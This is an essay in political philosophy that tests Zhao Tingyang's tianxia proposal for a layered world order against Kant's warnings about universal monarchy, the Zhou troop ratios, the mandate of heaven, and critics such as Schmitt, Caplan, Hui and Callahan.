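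Yang's second argument is more damaging. He takes it from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who attacked the League of Nations in the 1920s and joined the Nazi party in 1933. The League tried to restrict war, but somebody had to decide which acts broke the peace, and Schmitt kept asking who that would be (*quis judicabit*). When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 because Germany had not paid its reparations, this did not count as a war of aggression. Schmitt concluded that strong states decided such cases and were using the League as a front. He also complained about a new vocabulary that replaced "war" with "sanctions", "police measures" and "punitive expeditions", the last of which is also on Zhao's list.

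Yang thinks that the question becomes even more urgent under a world government, which could intervene anywhere. Such a government would have cases to decide, since Zhao admits that tianxia may not remove political and economic conflicts between states. In their correspondence, Debray asked Zhao who would elect the world government, to whom it would answer and in which language it would work. According to Yang, Zhao conceded that the concrete institutions of power are hard to imagine in advance.

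Zhao raises a version of this question himself in *Debating China's Future*, where he asks who is to underwrite a system that rejects the idea of a "chosen state". He answers that China would want only to be a part of it. In the 2024 interview he calls the fear of a China-centred order completely unfounded. In both replies, he says only that China would not be in charge.

Zhao comes closest to a positive answer with a voting scheme he calls "smart democracy". In the interview, he says that everyone first votes on what is desirable, and then a scientific committee decides which of the chosen aims are feasible. In the book's version, as Zarrow reports it, each person has one positive and one negative vote, and two committees of researchers, one from the natural sciences and one from the humanities, can veto the result. In both versions, experts can block what the public has chosen. Zhao accepts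 this and describes the scheme as democracy combined with elitism. But the scheme is for choosing policies, and it leaves open who would judge a dispute between the centre and a sub-state that refused to obey.

Schmitt's question of who decides does not refute every world order. Any national constitution also leaves somebody with the last word, and we don't conclude that all constitutions are shams. Kant knew that a ruler who needs no master cannot be found, and he still wanted people to live in states. A world order should be judged by whether those who decide have to answer to the people affected. Even if Zhao is right that a philosopher cannot design institutions for a distant future in detail, who decides is more than a detail, because Kant defined despotism by who makes the laws and who carries them out.

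Xu defends Zhao against his critics in general, arguing that many of them misunderstand his theory and that it differs from the ancient concept, although he borrowed its core meanings. She answers, among others, the political scientist William Callahan, who asked in a 2008 article whether Chinese visions of world order offered a new hegemony. A note in the 2017 reprint of Xu's article explains that by "universalisation" Zhao means imposing one's own ideology on others and trying to deprive them of their culture. Zhao rejects this, so a critic who accuses him of wanting it has misread him.

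Xu separates the theory from the ancient concept, which weakens Zarrow's historical evidence, because how emperors used a line from Mencius does not settle what Zhao is proposing now. But the separation also creates a problem for Zhao, who takes the contrast between tianxia and guo from ancient usage and can't keep the helpful parts of that usage and drop the rest. It also does little to answer Yang, who wrote four years later and relied on Zhao's own claim that the world needs a highest political unit.

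Zhao's denial does hold against the narrower charge that he is proposing a planet-sized nation-state that governs its provinces from one capital, since he would let the sub-states run many of their own affairs. But Kant's universal monarchy did not have to be that centralised, and the centre that Zhao described in 2009 would qualify as one. Nobody can say whether the looser tianxia of 2024 would also qualify until Zhao explains who would set the world's taxes and who could overrule a government. He might do better to accept Kant's term and argue that this universal monarchy would be safe because the sub-states would be strong enough to overthrow a centre that abused its position.

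## Can a layered order restrain the power at its centre?

Zhao's most concrete protection against a despotic centre is the ratio of its troops and land to those of the sub-states. In the Zhou system, Zhao reports, the royal centre commanded six troop divisions, a large sub-state three, a middle-sized one two and a small one a single division. The king directly ruled King-land, a territory about twice the size of a large sub-state and four times the size of a middle-sized one. The sub-states governed the rest, and people could move to any sub-state and work there. A centre that betrayed justice or abused its responsibilities lost its legitimacy, and revolution against it became rightful.

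Zhao thinks that these limits made it nearly impossible for any power to dominate the rest, and that the threat of revolution kept the centre from becoming oppressive. Kant thought that a ruler also needs a master, but he could not find one. If Zhao is right, the sub-states of tianxia would together fill that role.

Zhao takes the numbers from the *Institutions of Zhou*, which describes the royal government; the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle; and a history of military systems by the twelfth-century scholar Chen Fuliang. The *Institutions* sets a division at 12,500 men, which would give the king 75,000. But most historians date that book to several centuries after the founding of the dynasty, and it describes how a government ought to look. Inscriptions on bronzes from the dynasty's first centuries mention six royal armies in the west and eight more in the east, over twice what the ratio allows.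 So the ratio is better evidence of what later writers considered a good balance than of the forces the early kings had, though we can still test it as a proposal.

### Six divisions against three

The centre can beat any single sub-state, since even a large one has only half its strength. A rebellion therefore needs allies, and two large sub-states together would match the centre's strength.

| Rebels | Rebel divisions | Divisions against them | Stronger side |
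|---|---|---|---|
| One large sub-state | 3 | 6 | The centre |
| Two large sub-states | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| Two large and one small | 7 | 6 | The rebels |
| Three large | 9 | 6 | The rebels |
| Two large, after a third joins the centre | 6 | 9 | The centre |

The centre has six divisions and each large sub-state has three, so three large sub-states acting together outnumber the centre by nine to six. If one of them joins the centre, its three divisions move from one side to the other, and the centre outnumbers the remaining two by nine to six. If it stays neutral instead, the two sides are equal at six divisions each.

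So the centre can survive a revolt by winning over one of the rebels. It can promise a wavering ruler a favourable border or confirm an heir whose claim is in doubt. Small sub-states may side with the centre without any bribe, because a large neighbour outnumbers them by three to one and they may have no other protector.

A revolt would also be hard to start. The first sub-state to rebel would face at least twice its own force until others joined. Every sub-state would gain from a better centre whether or not it had fought for one, so each ruler would prefer that another go first. The centre also supervises conditions inside the sub-states, which would make it hard for conspirators to agree in secret.

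Zhao has used a game of this kind himself. The political consultant Henry Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, explains that Zhao's book *The Whirlpool That Produced China* compares the formation of China to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can win a large prize, the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to catch a hare alone. Zhao uses the comparison to stress how tempting the prize was. Under a bad centre, a sub-state that doubts the others will join it in resisting does better to obey.

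The table leaves out a good deal. Zhao can hardly think that the larger side always wins, since by his own account the Zhou, with the help of several other tribes, overthrew a people more than ten times their number. The ratios also compare the centre with only one sub-state at a time. Suppose each of the thousand or so tribes under the Zhou had become a small sub-state with one division. Together they would have had about a thousand divisions to the king's six, and no king could have governed if they all persistently opposed him.

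That is a strength of the design, and few modern states have anything like it. It protects people from a centre so bad that nearly everyone turns on it, but much less from one that wrongs a few sub-states at a time.

### Whose armies are they?

The divisions belong to the governments of the sub-states, but the victims of despotism, as Kant understood it, include ordinary citizens. A centre could oppress them with the help of the rulers who are supposed to restrain it. Suppose it let the rulers of the two largest sub-states exploit their subjects in return for loyalty. The centre and these two sub-states would have twelve divisions between them, so the other sub-states would need at least thirteen to outnumber them. The two rulers would have no reason to revolt, and their subjects would have no army to revolt with.

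Free migration lets those subjects leave a bad ruler and take their labour and taxes with them. Zhao could also treat their choice of where to live as evidence of people's hearts that doesn't rely on an official's judgement. But migration hurts a bad sub-state more than a bad centre, because the centre's laws apply wherever people go.

Giving whole sub-states a right to leave would put more pressure on the centre. In his own English version of the paper, Zhao writes that a nation may stay outside the system if it lives in peace with the members, but he doesn't say whether a member may withdraw. Withdrawal would require far less sacrifice than a revolution, and a centre that could lose its members one by one would have a reason to treat each one well. The right would need some guarantee, though, since a sub-state that tried to leave would face six divisions on its own.

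### Who decides that the mandate is lost?

The mandate of heaven, the doctrine that a ruler who abuses power loses the right to rule, justifies revolution. The Zhou used it to explain why they were entitled to replace the Shang. Revolution has one clear advantage over the freedom of the pen, the safeguard Kant relied on, because a ruler can suppress pamphlets but cannot enforce a ban on a revolt by an army already larger than his own.

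In Zhao's system, the centre examines the legitimacy of each sub-state without being examined itself, and he doesn't name anyone who decides that the mandate is lost. Confucian writers looked to the people for a sign of heaven's will, and Mencius quotes an old saying that heaven sees as the people see. But the people may disagree, and Zhao distrusts votes as a way of finding out what they want.

In practice, people usually decided whether a rebel had the mandate after the fighting, by whether he had won, and treated those who lost as bandits. According to a review in the Asian Review of Books, nobody could seriously claim the mandate without controlling the Middle Kingdom, so a claimant had to win much of the war first. The mandate therefore doesn't help a sub-state judge beforehand whether a revolt is just.

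Wars to replace a dynasty could be terrible. Hopwood-Phillips writes that Chu forces buried 200,000 captured soldiers alive in 207 BC, during the revolt that ended the Qin empire, and that the Mongols and the Manchus needed decades of war to replace the Song and the Ming. He is a polemical critic, ancient death tolls are unreliable, and foreign invasions are poor evidence of how destructive a rising of sub-states would be. Still, the doctrine seems to have done more to justify changes of dynasty afterwards than to make them less violent.

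The harm a revolt would do also weakens the threat of one. Sensible sub-states will revolt only if the centre's rule is worse than the war needed to end it, so the centre can commit any abuse short of that without provoking a revolt. Modern weapons make war so destructive that these abuses could be severe.

### Kant's case against a right to revolt

Kant rejected any right of revolution. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he argued that even a constitution cannot authorise a power in the state to resist a supreme ruler who breaks it, because whoever could judge and restrain the ruler would be the real head of state. By the same argument, if three large sub-states in tianxia may judge and depose the centre, they are the highest power and ought to be restrained themselves.

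The argument works better against a permanent office than against a coalition. Three sub-states that could combine don't make the world's laws or collect its taxes, and they may separate after a revolt. The centre can be supreme in ordinary times while its rulers know that enough of its members could remove it. Kant shows that a legal right of revolution needs a judge, and Zhao doesn't provide one. But Zhao's claim about the balance of forces requires only that fear of a revolution affects a ruler, which Kant doesn't disprove.

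Kant also had a low opinion of balances of power. In *Theory and Practice* he compared the hope of lasting peace through a European balance of power to a house in Swift that was so perfectly balanced that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it. Similarly, when two large sub-states face the centre with six divisions on each side, one small sub-state can upset the balance.

Kant's doctrine and the mandate of heaven differ less once a revolution has succeeded. Kant held that people must then obey the new government as they had obeyed the old one, however wrong the revolt was. A believer in the mandate would also obey the new ruler, but would say that heaven had chosen him.

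Kant did allow a milder kind of resistance. Fang points to a passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* where the people may lawfully resist the executive through their representatives in parliament, who can refuse the government's demands. Kant thought a long failure to resist abuses in this way was a sure sign that the people were corrupt. Sub-states could do something similar by withholding the contributions they owe to the common wealth. But the centre has its own territory, King-land, which is as large as two large sub-states, so it could hold out for a long time without those contributions.

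The layered order also fails Kant's test of separated powers. It divides power between the centre and the sub-states, but inside the centre the same government makes the laws and enforces them. By Kant's definition, the centre would therefore be despotic even if it behaved well and the sub-states stood ready to overthrow it. Fear of being overthrown might make it cautious, but it could still change an inconvenient law as long as it didn't provoke too many sub-states at once.

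### Order from the top, independence below

The sub-states can restrain the centre only if they have some power of their own. Yet Zhao wants political order to come down from the top, and he thinks an institution is sound only if it can work at every level. He uses this test against democracy, which he complains most liberals take for granted at home but reject between countries.

The same test also puts the sub-states at risk. Zhao describes the Zhou system as a monarchy with some aristocratic elements. If every level has to repeat one institution, a sub-state that elects its government doesn't fit, and the centre may refuse to recognise it. Zhao could reply that the consistency he wants between levels leaves room for variety. The United States Constitution, for example, guarantees every state a republican form of government and leaves the details to the state.

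Like Zhao, Kant wanted every state to have the same kind of government, in his case a republican one. But his *Perpetual Peace* forbids any state to interfere by force in the constitution of another. Zhao leaves it to the centre, which has the largest army, to judge the other states.

Zhao offsets this descending order with an ethical one that begins in the family and extends upward to the state and the world. He regards the family as the strongest evidence of human love and obligation. He also holds that a political system is valid only if it is a good ethical system, which in principle lets people at the bottom judge those at the top. But he gives them no way to enforce their judgement. The family is also an odd model for an order that depends on the threat of revolution, since children don't depose their parents. Fang notes that Kant called paternalistic government "the greatest despotism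 thinkable".

The armed sub-states have an advantage over the local governments in Kant's theory, which, on Fang's account, have only the power the sovereign grants them. A Zhou sub-state would still have its army after the centre withdrew its recognition. Its independence would therefore rest on that army, and Zhao's principle that order descends from the top would count against that independence.

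### How the Zhou lost control

Zhao concedes that the balance failed because the centre was too weak to cope with the ambitions of the stronger sub-states. He writes that the system declined, absurdly, because it was "too good to exist". He takes the diagnosis from Li Si, chief minister of the Qin empire.

Li Si was defending his own policy when he made this argument. In 221 BC, other advisers wanted the first emperor to give his sons distant lands to rule. Li Si answered that the Zhou kings had given land to their relatives, whose descendants attacked one another like enemies while the king could not stop them. The emperor followed his advice.

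The evidence on the Zhou largely supports Li Si. Their order began with the conquest of the Shang. The Duke of Zhou then fought rebels in the east, and the dynasty founded new states there to hold the land. Xunzi, the philosopher Zhao quotes on assent, reports that the duke founded seventy-one states and that men of the royal clan ruled fifty-three of them. So most of these sub-states were not independent peoples who had decided to join. The early peace may have owed less to any ratio between the armies than to the fact that the king's brothers and cousins commanded them, and such family loyalty fades over a few generations.

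By 707 BC the king could no longer punish even one disobedient sub-state. He marched against Zheng with troops from three other sub-states and lost. The state of Jin later raised six armies, as many as the king was supposed to have. Zhao cites a *Zuozhuan* passage for the rule that no state should have more than half the king's strength. The passage is about 559 BC, when Jin had cut its forces back to three armies, and the chronicler approved because this complied with the rule. Jin had broken the rule for years, and the king had been unable to enforce it.

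Qin went further than Jin, removing the last Zhou king in 256 BC and defeating its last rival in 221 BC. In 1795 Kant warned of one power outgrowing the others and turning into a universal monarchy, and it would be hard to find a better example than Qin. He expected despotism to end in anarchy, and the Qin empire did collapse within about fifteen years. But Qin's despotism arose from the disorder that a weak centre had allowed, and Kant said less about despotism arising this way.

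### Does the later empire count against the idea?

Many critics judge tianxia by the empires that came after the Zhou. In *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*, the political scientist Victoria Hui (2018) attacks the view that a shared Confucian culture kept East Asia peaceful. She mainly criticises David Kang, who argues that China rarely fought the neighbours that had adopted its institutions and culture. Kang lists six major wars between 1368 and 1841, but counts only two of them as wars between such states. One of his sources, a chronicle from the Chinese army's publishing house, lists 831 campaigns in the same period, or nearly two a year.

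Hui also points out that the Han and later dynasties conquered northern Korea and northern Vietnam and turned them into provinces, so the Ming could later speak of recovering them. Confucian officials described the Xiongnu, a people of the northern steppe, as having human faces and animal hearts. On this view, punitive expeditions against barbarians became a duty. The Qing followed the same logic when they destroyed the Dzungars for having "turned their back on civilization".

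Hun Joon Kim reaches a similar conclusion. In a 2016 article quoted in *Whither Chinese IR?* (Chu 2020), Kim argues that China's moral leadership and its neighbours' voluntary submission prove to be myths when viewed from the periphery, and attributes them to "structural power". Chu groups this charge with Callahan's.

The figure of 831 campaigns is limited evidence, because it doesn't show how large they were, and Hui gives no comparable count for Europe. She also mentions a treaty of 1571 in which a Mongol leader promised to respect the Ming border, so even relations with the steppe were not always hostile. But her evidence does show how a centre can misuse the power to punish. The officials who declared a people uncivilised served the same ruler who sent the army. No coalition of sub-states could stop him, because the empire governed its core lands through appointed officials and had no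 armed sub-states there.

This last point helps Zhao. He says that the first emperor distorted the concept and, according to the Asian Review of Books, admits that later dynasties used the Zhou ideal for their own ends. If the system ended with the Qin unification, the Ming and Qing campaigns are not evidence of how a layered order works, and his reply to Hui succeeds as far as institutions are concerned.

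The fall of the Zhou can't be called a mere distortion of the system, because the system let one member conquer all the others. Qin was a sub-state, and it grew with the independence and the army that the system allowed it. Zhao might reply that a single failure proves little, but so does a single success, and the Zhou are his only case of the full system in practice.

His reply doesn't settle Kim's objection either. A sub-state that pays its contributions and attends the ceremonies may approve of the centre, or its ruler may simply have judged the centre's army too strong to resist. It would be just as hard to tell these apart in any future tianxia that treated obedience as a sign of people's hearts.

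### Strong enough to rule, weak enough to overthrow

Zhao therefore needs a centre strong enough to stop an ambitious sub-state but weak enough for mistreated sub-states to overthrow. He calls this a "paradoxical problem of institutional design" and says that it challenges us to renew the old concept.

The two demands don't strictly contradict each other. The design works as long as the centre is stronger than the largest group that would attack a just centre out of ambition, but weaker than the group that would rise against an unjust one. With a centre of six divisions, it works if large sub-states never join together out of ambition and at least three always join together against injustice.

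So Zhao has to hope that injustice unites more sub-states than ambition does. This hope is reasonable, because many sub-states can share a grievance against the centre. Those who conspire to seize its power have a reason to keep their group small, since only a few can share that power afterwards.

But a ruler who wants the centre's power usually won't admit it. He will say that the centre has lost the mandate, and the other rulers must decide whether to believe him. They could wrongly trust him and bring down a good centre, or wrongly doubt him and leave a bad one in place.

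The balance also has to survive changes in strength. A large sub-state whose army grows one per cent a year faster than the centre's will catch up with it in about seventy years. If the difference is only a tenth of one per cent, catching up takes about seven centuries, still less than the life of the Zhou dynasty. To preserve the ratio, the centre would have to hold back any sub-state that grew too fast, or arm itself to keep pace. But Zhao leaves the sub-states in charge of their own economies, and if the centre's army keeps pace with the strongest sub-state's, it will soon outgrow the armies of all the others.

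One could give the centre more troops. With twelve divisions it would have been harder for Qin to overcome, but a rebellion would then need five large sub-states instead of three. Chu observes that Zhao has expressed support for order over disorder, which suggests that he would choose the stronger centre if he had to. He would then be giving up some protection against despotism to keep the peace, which is the exchange Kant warned against.

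### Dividing sovereignty instead

In the Zhou design, restraining the centre ultimately depends on who has more soldiers, but in modern federations it doesn't. The United States Army could defeat the forces of any single state. To keep it in check, Californians rely on courts, elections, and officers who would refuse an unlawful order. A centre can be far stronger than its members and still be restrained if the people who carry its weapons obey the law. Kant's worry about distance applies to that condition, because a world government would have to watch officials very far from the capital.

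Thomas Pogge goes further and wants no supreme level. His 1992 article *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* proposes spreading political authority over units of many sizes, from the neighbourhood to the world, so that people are citizens of several units and no unit dominates the others. He rejects the assumption, which he finds in Hobbes and Kant, that a legal order needs one final authority. Constitutional democracies divide power between legislatures, governments and courts, and they have not collapsed for lack of a sovereign.

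Pogge's scheme would make revolution less necessary. A sub-state that thought the centre had exceeded its authority could disobey on that question and keep cooperating on others. But two levels may both claim the right to decide the same question. In 1861 the American states went to war over whether they could leave the Union, and more than 600,000 soldiers died. Pogge's scheme can't rule out that kind of conflict. Under his scheme, though, such a conflict would be a breakdown, whereas the Zhou design relies on the threat of one as its main safeguard. Zhao could not easily accept Pogge's scheme, because he insists on a highest political unit.

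The German philosopher Otfried Höffe defends a federal world republic, which is closer to what Zhao wants because its centre would have coercive powers. In *Demokratie im Zeitalter der Globalisierung* (1999), he limits this republic to tasks that smaller units can't manage. Its legislature would have one chamber for the world's citizens and another for the states, and would be separate from the government and the courts. Fang groups Höffe with Kleingeld among those who read Kant's own world republic as this kind of union. Authority in such a union starts with citizens and their states, and the centre has to justify each power it takes on. This reverses the order that Zhao takes from Mozi.

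Höffe's republic answers Kant better than the Zhou system does. Those who command its forces can't rewrite its laws, the states vote on the laws that bind them, and disputes can go to court before they lead to revolution. But Zhao's design is stronger in one respect. If the officials of a world republic began to ignore its courts, the member states might no longer have the armies to resist them.

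A world republic could borrow from the Zhou by giving its centre only a small force of its own, so that it had to ask the members for troops to enforce a judgement. If most members thought the judgement unjust, they could refuse to send them, and nobody would have to risk starting a revolt. But such a centre would be slow to act, and a powerful member could defy it whenever the others were unwilling to fight. Zhao would probably object that the United Nations already has these faults.

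## Does having no outside remove the danger or add to it?

The sub-states' armies would restrain the centre from inside tianxia. The rulers Kant knew also had to fear their neighbours, who could invade them, shelter their critics or govern better. A complete tianxia would have no neighbours to fear. Its principle of no outside (wuwai), which Zhao ranks among the most important parts of his theory, forbids anyone to exclude a people from the order.

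### Why Zhao wants nothing left outside

Zhao thinks no state is safe in a disorderly world. Enlarging the orderly area doesn't solve the problem, since trouble can still come from beyond its new edge. Zhao concludes that a political system can promise universal and perpetual peace only when nothing is outside it.

A conqueror could also create a world with no outsiders, so Zhao pairs "no outsider" with "no pagan", meaning that nobody may treat a people as incompatible with the rest because of its beliefs or way of life. Each claim would fail without the other. An empire that ruled the whole earth but despised some of its subjects as heathens would have enemies at home. Peoples who respected one another's beliefs could still go to war over a river if they had no common order. Zhao supports both claims with an old argument that heaven is impartial, so all under heaven must belong to all peoples.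 He takes this to rule out a chosen people and the dominance of any one religion.

He also retells a story about a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and didn't want it back, because another man of Jing would have it. Confucius said he should have left out Jing, and Laozi said he should have left out the man as well. The wider the circle, the less anyone has lost. But the story works only because the owner himself, not the finder, accepts the loss.

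Zhao sees the opposite attitude in Carl Schmitt, who held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. Schmitt meant a public enemy (*hostis*), one that a people fights collectively, not a personal one (*inimicus*). Zhao calls Schmitt's view an honest description of Western politics. He thinks harmony becomes possible in a world without public enemies.

### Emergencies without an enemy

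One could argue that having no outside makes despotism less likely, though Zhao doesn't argue this himself. Rulers often excuse censorship, secret trials and conscription by pointing to an enemy. If no people can be an enemy, rulers lose that excuse.

The economist Bryan Caplan opposes world government, but his comments on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* support the argument. In the novel, three super-states fight a war that none of them can win, and the war keeps all three regimes in power. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan says he thinks such regimes survive by making their subjects fear "vicious external enemies", not by keeping them poor.

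But a ruler who has no foreign enemy can look for one at home. *Re-Worlding China*, an essay published by E-International Relations, retells a traditional story in which Confucius, newly in office, has a rival called Mao executed for his treacherous character. Mao was so eloquent that he had been drawing away Confucius's students. The story may well be a later invention, but the essay's moral, that even a saint in power will blame others when relations break down, is plausible. In a world without foreigners, accusers could not say that a critic served a foreign power, but they could still call him an enemy of harmony, and he would have no other country to flee to.

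A state can also face emergencies without having an enemy. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's warning that people who want a world government to handle "global catastrophic risks" may be preparing the way for something worse, a global totalitarian state. A war ends when one side surrenders, but a government founded to control the climate or prevent pandemics could keep its emergency powers for generations and truthfully say that the danger had not passed.

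### How rivals restrain a ruler

Kant's argument for keeping an outside appears in *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), a half-playful retelling of Genesis as a history of civilisation. He imagines farmers and townspeople who live under human rulers, surrounded by nomadic herders who recognise no lord but God. The two groups are always at war or in danger of it, and Kant thinks the danger keeps both free. In the passage Fang quotes, he adds that even in his own day the danger of war is "the sole thing that moderates despotism".

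Kant argues that a ruler who fears attack needs a powerful state, and a powerful state needs wealth. People produce wealth only if they are free to run their own enterprises, so the ruler has to leave them some freedom, whatever he would prefer.

In Kant's story, the luxury of the towns gradually attracts the herders, and the two peoples merge without a conquest. The danger of war disappears, and freedom disappears with it. Kant describes the outcome as tyranny combined with "soulless" luxury, nine years before he warned of a soulless despotism. This ought to worry Zhao more than Kant's remarks about conquest, because Zhao's whirlpool also merges peoples by attraction. If Kant is right here, the danger of despotism is the same whether or not the last outsiders joined willingly.

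Two years earlier, in *Idea for a Universal History*, Kant had applied the same reasoning to modern Europe. Its states depended on one another so closely that none could neglect its internal culture without losing influence to the rest. A ruler who restricted civil freedom would damage trade, and with it his power abroad. Kant expected rulers to lift restrictions for this reason, and enlightenment to follow and eventually reach the rulers themselves.

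Fang thinks public criticism has a chance of working in an ordinary state because rivals abroad force the ruler to leave his people free enough to learn to judge him. The ruler of a world state would have no such rivals, which is one reason Fang rejects even a voluntary, republican world state.

Kant's example in the 1786 essay was China, which he thought had lost every trace of freedom because it had no powerful enemy to fear. This is a poor example, because most Chinese peasants of his day were legally free, while many peasants in Kant's East Prussia were still serfs even though Prussia constantly expected war.

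Ancient China offers a much better case in Li Si, the minister from whom Zhao takes his diagnosis of the Zhou decline. In 237 BC the king of Qin ordered all foreign-born officials to leave. Li Si, who came from the rival state of Chu, protested that Qin would be handing its talent to its enemies, and the king withdrew the order. By 213 BC Qin had no rival states left, and its king had become the first emperor. Li Si proposed burning privately owned copies of the classics and the philosophers, and executing anyone who used the past to criticise the present. The emperor agreed. Later historians disliked the Qin and may have exaggerated the burning, and a new empire had other reasons to fear old books. Still, Li Si argued for tolerating outsiders when Qin had rivals who could use them, and for silencing critics after those rivals were gone.

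Kant goes too far in calling the danger of war the only restraint on despotism. War also ruins countries and gives rulers their best excuse for harsh measures, as Zhao's argument implies. Kant himself complained in *Idea* that rulers had no money for schools because they had set it aside for the next war.

The link between wealth and freedom is also weaker than Kant thought. A ruler with enough oil can pay for an army without help from free citizens, and many modern governments allow private business while banning opposition newspapers. Kant's argument depends on commercial freedom leading to the freedom to criticise, which may never happen.

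The argument may also count against Kant's own league. If rulers behave well only because they fear war, a league that keeps the peace would make them behave worse. Kant partly accepted this in 1786, when he wrote that war was still indispensable for the progress of culture, and that everlasting peace would do good only once culture was complete, "God knows when". Fang can avoid the problem because the pressure he describes comes largely from competition in industry and commerce, which would continue under a league. If rulers need rivals but not wars, Zhao would have to find a substitute for those rivals once they had all joined tianxia.

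### Tyrannies with nothing to envy

In Kant's argument, rival states restrain rulers who might otherwise become despots, whereas Caplan is concerned with rulers who are already despots. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks, sets out his argument. A post at Econlib (2005) gives its central step, which is about succession.

A totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find new leaders as committed as the old ones. It could raise them in isolation from the rest of the world, but a country that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind its rivals. If it stays open, its future leaders are exposed to what Caplan calls "demoralizing outside influences". Boris Yeltsin, a former member of the Soviet leadership, visited an ordinary supermarket near Houston in 1989. He later wrote that the sight of the full shelves made him feel sick with despair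 for the Soviet people. Two years later he helped dissolve the Soviet Union.

A world government could isolate its future leaders without falling behind any rival, and those leaders would find no better-run foreign country even if they looked. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger.

His argument works only if the outside is freer than the tyranny. Each of Orwell's super-states has others outside it, but they all have the same system and "prop one another up". So a world divided between two empires of the same kind might be no safer than a world with one.

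Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this is guesswork. The legal scholar Ilya Somin endorses Caplan's argument on The Volokh Conspiracy. Somin guesses that even if a world government formed, the probability of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50 per cent, but he thinks a much smaller risk should still worry us. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because only Somin's assumes that a world government has formed, and neither is based on data.

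History also shows that an outside is neither enough to bring down a tyranny nor always necessary. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations next to one of the world's most successful countries. The Qin empire collapsed soon after it had defeated all its rival states. These cases still leave a weaker version of Caplan's point, that a tyranny will probably last longer without outside pressure. Zhao doesn't intend his centre to become a tyranny, but the danger Caplan describes begins only after a government has gone wrong.

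### Refuge and a foreign press

Rivalry aside, people also need foreign countries to move to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* defends globalisation but opposes a global government, partly because those it harmed could not "vote with their feet". An essay published by the World Government Research Network argues that losing the option to emigrate would be worse than losing diversity and competition, though not as bad as a global despotism. The option to leave also benefits many people who stay, because a ruler who may lose his engineers has a reason to treat them well.

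Writers can also use foreign countries to publish what their ruler forbids, as Kant did. In 1792 the censors in Berlin refused permission for the second part of what became *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*. Kant got permission instead from the philosophy faculty at Jena, outside Prussia. The book appeared in 1793, the same year he called freedom of the pen the people's only safeguard, and he had needed a foreign university to exercise that freedom. The king reprimanded him in 1794 and Kant promised to stop writing about religion, but people could already read the book.

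### May a people stay out?

Some of these benefits would survive if a few countries took up Zhao's offer to stay "at large", in peace with the members. But he then writes that nobody may be "let to be an outsider", and near the end of the same paper that globalisation has involved all societies so deeply that "nothing could be at large".

These statements would be compatible if "no outside" meant only that members could not exclude any nation that wanted to join. This is the more attractive interpretation, since it places a duty on the members and leaves other nations free to stay out. But Zhao's argument for peace requires more. If peace is perpetual only when nothing is external, then a single nation outside makes it insecure, however well that nation behaves. Zhao has to give up either his claim that peace needs a complete order or nations' right to refuse.

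A nation's right to stay out would be worth keeping. The centre would have to offer good terms to get a reluctant nation to join, and members could see how people lived without the centre. Countries outside could also shelter fugitives and print banned books. But the right depends on living in peace, and Zhao doesn't say who judges whether a nation is doing so. If the centre does, it could treat a country that shelters fugitives or prints banned books as hostile, and the country would lose its right to stay out.

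The right to stay out could also become useless without anyone violating it. If every nation joined freely, the right would protect nobody unless members could also leave.

The benefits of an outside would end at different times. Rivalry would end first, as soon as the remaining outsiders were too weak to compete with the centre. Refuge and publishing could last much longer, because one small country can take in exiles and print books if it doesn't depend on the centre's goodwill. A cautious founder might even keep a few countries outside on purpose, but Zhao couldn't agree to that without abandoning his argument for perpetual peace.

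### Could sub-states do the work of foreign countries?

Zhao's best reply is that people in a layered order can move to another sub-state. Confucius and later teachers travelled between the courts of the Zhou sub-states, looking for a ruler who would listen. Such an order has also sometimes protected people from its own centre. When the emperor Charles V outlawed Martin Luther throughout the Holy Roman Empire in 1521, the Elector of Saxony, one of Charles's own princes, hid him in a castle.

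But the Elector could protect Luther only because he could defy the emperor, and the great age of travelling philosophers came after the Zhou king had lost control of the sub-states. To escape the centre, a person needs both freedom to migrate and a sub-state that may refuse to hand him over. Under Zhao's rules, the centre could treat such a refusal as a breach of universal law and send an army. A right of asylum against the centre, or a rule that no sub-state has to enforce another's censorship, would therefore do more to replace an outside than freedom of movement alone.

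Competition for migrants would give the rulers of sub-states the motive Kant described. People could also compare schools or courts in different sub-states and ask why their own were worse. They could not do this with the centre's policies, because there would be no other world tax or world supreme court to compare with theirs.

The centre would still have to fear revolt, because the sub-states have armies, but this fear need not protect its subjects' freedom. Kant's argument connects a ruler's fear with his subjects' freedom only when the ruler has to respond by strengthening his own state. A king who fears a foreign rival has to do this, since he can't control how fast the rival grows. The centre governs its rivals, so it could stay ahead by keeping them weak instead.

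### Ranks on the inside

Zhao's critics see a further danger in the claim to include everyone. If an order includes every people but still favours some over others, it has to rank them within itself.

The texts that Zhao cites for his principle offer some support for the critics' view. According to one, a verse in the *Book of Songs*, all land under heaven belongs to the king and everyone on it is his servant. The speaker is an official complaining that he has to do more than his share of the king's work.

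Zhao also cites an eleventh-century chronicle by Sima Guang for the saying that a true king has no outside. In the chronicle, the saying is part of an argument about protocol. When a Xiongnu ruler was due to visit the Han court in 51 BC, one adviser wanted to receive him as the head of an equal state, and the emperor agreed. The historian Xun Yue later objected that a king has no outside, so distant rulers owe him tribute and cannot count as his equals. Zhao takes the principle to mean that no people is an enemy, but Xun Yue used it to deny that another people could be an equal.

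William Callahan charged in his 2008 article that tianxia hides a hierarchy, and Chu quotes his claim that it offers "a new hegemony that reproduces China's hierarchical empire". Chu also lists him among the critics who find in these theories an implicit racism towards ethnic minorities and a rigid division between the West and everyone else.

Chu tests the charge on the Shanghai historian Xu Jilin, who is a harder case than Zhao because he proposes a "New Tianxia-ism" with no centre or hierarchy and explicitly condemns any return to a China-centred order. Chu argues that Xu still writes as a "Sinocentric Subject", because he assumes that a single, timeless China carries a universal civilisation while other nations have only particular cultures. Chu thinks even Xu's renunciation of Chinese superiority gives China a special place, because Xu doesn't treat Korea, Tibet or Vietnam as powers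 with any superiority to renounce.

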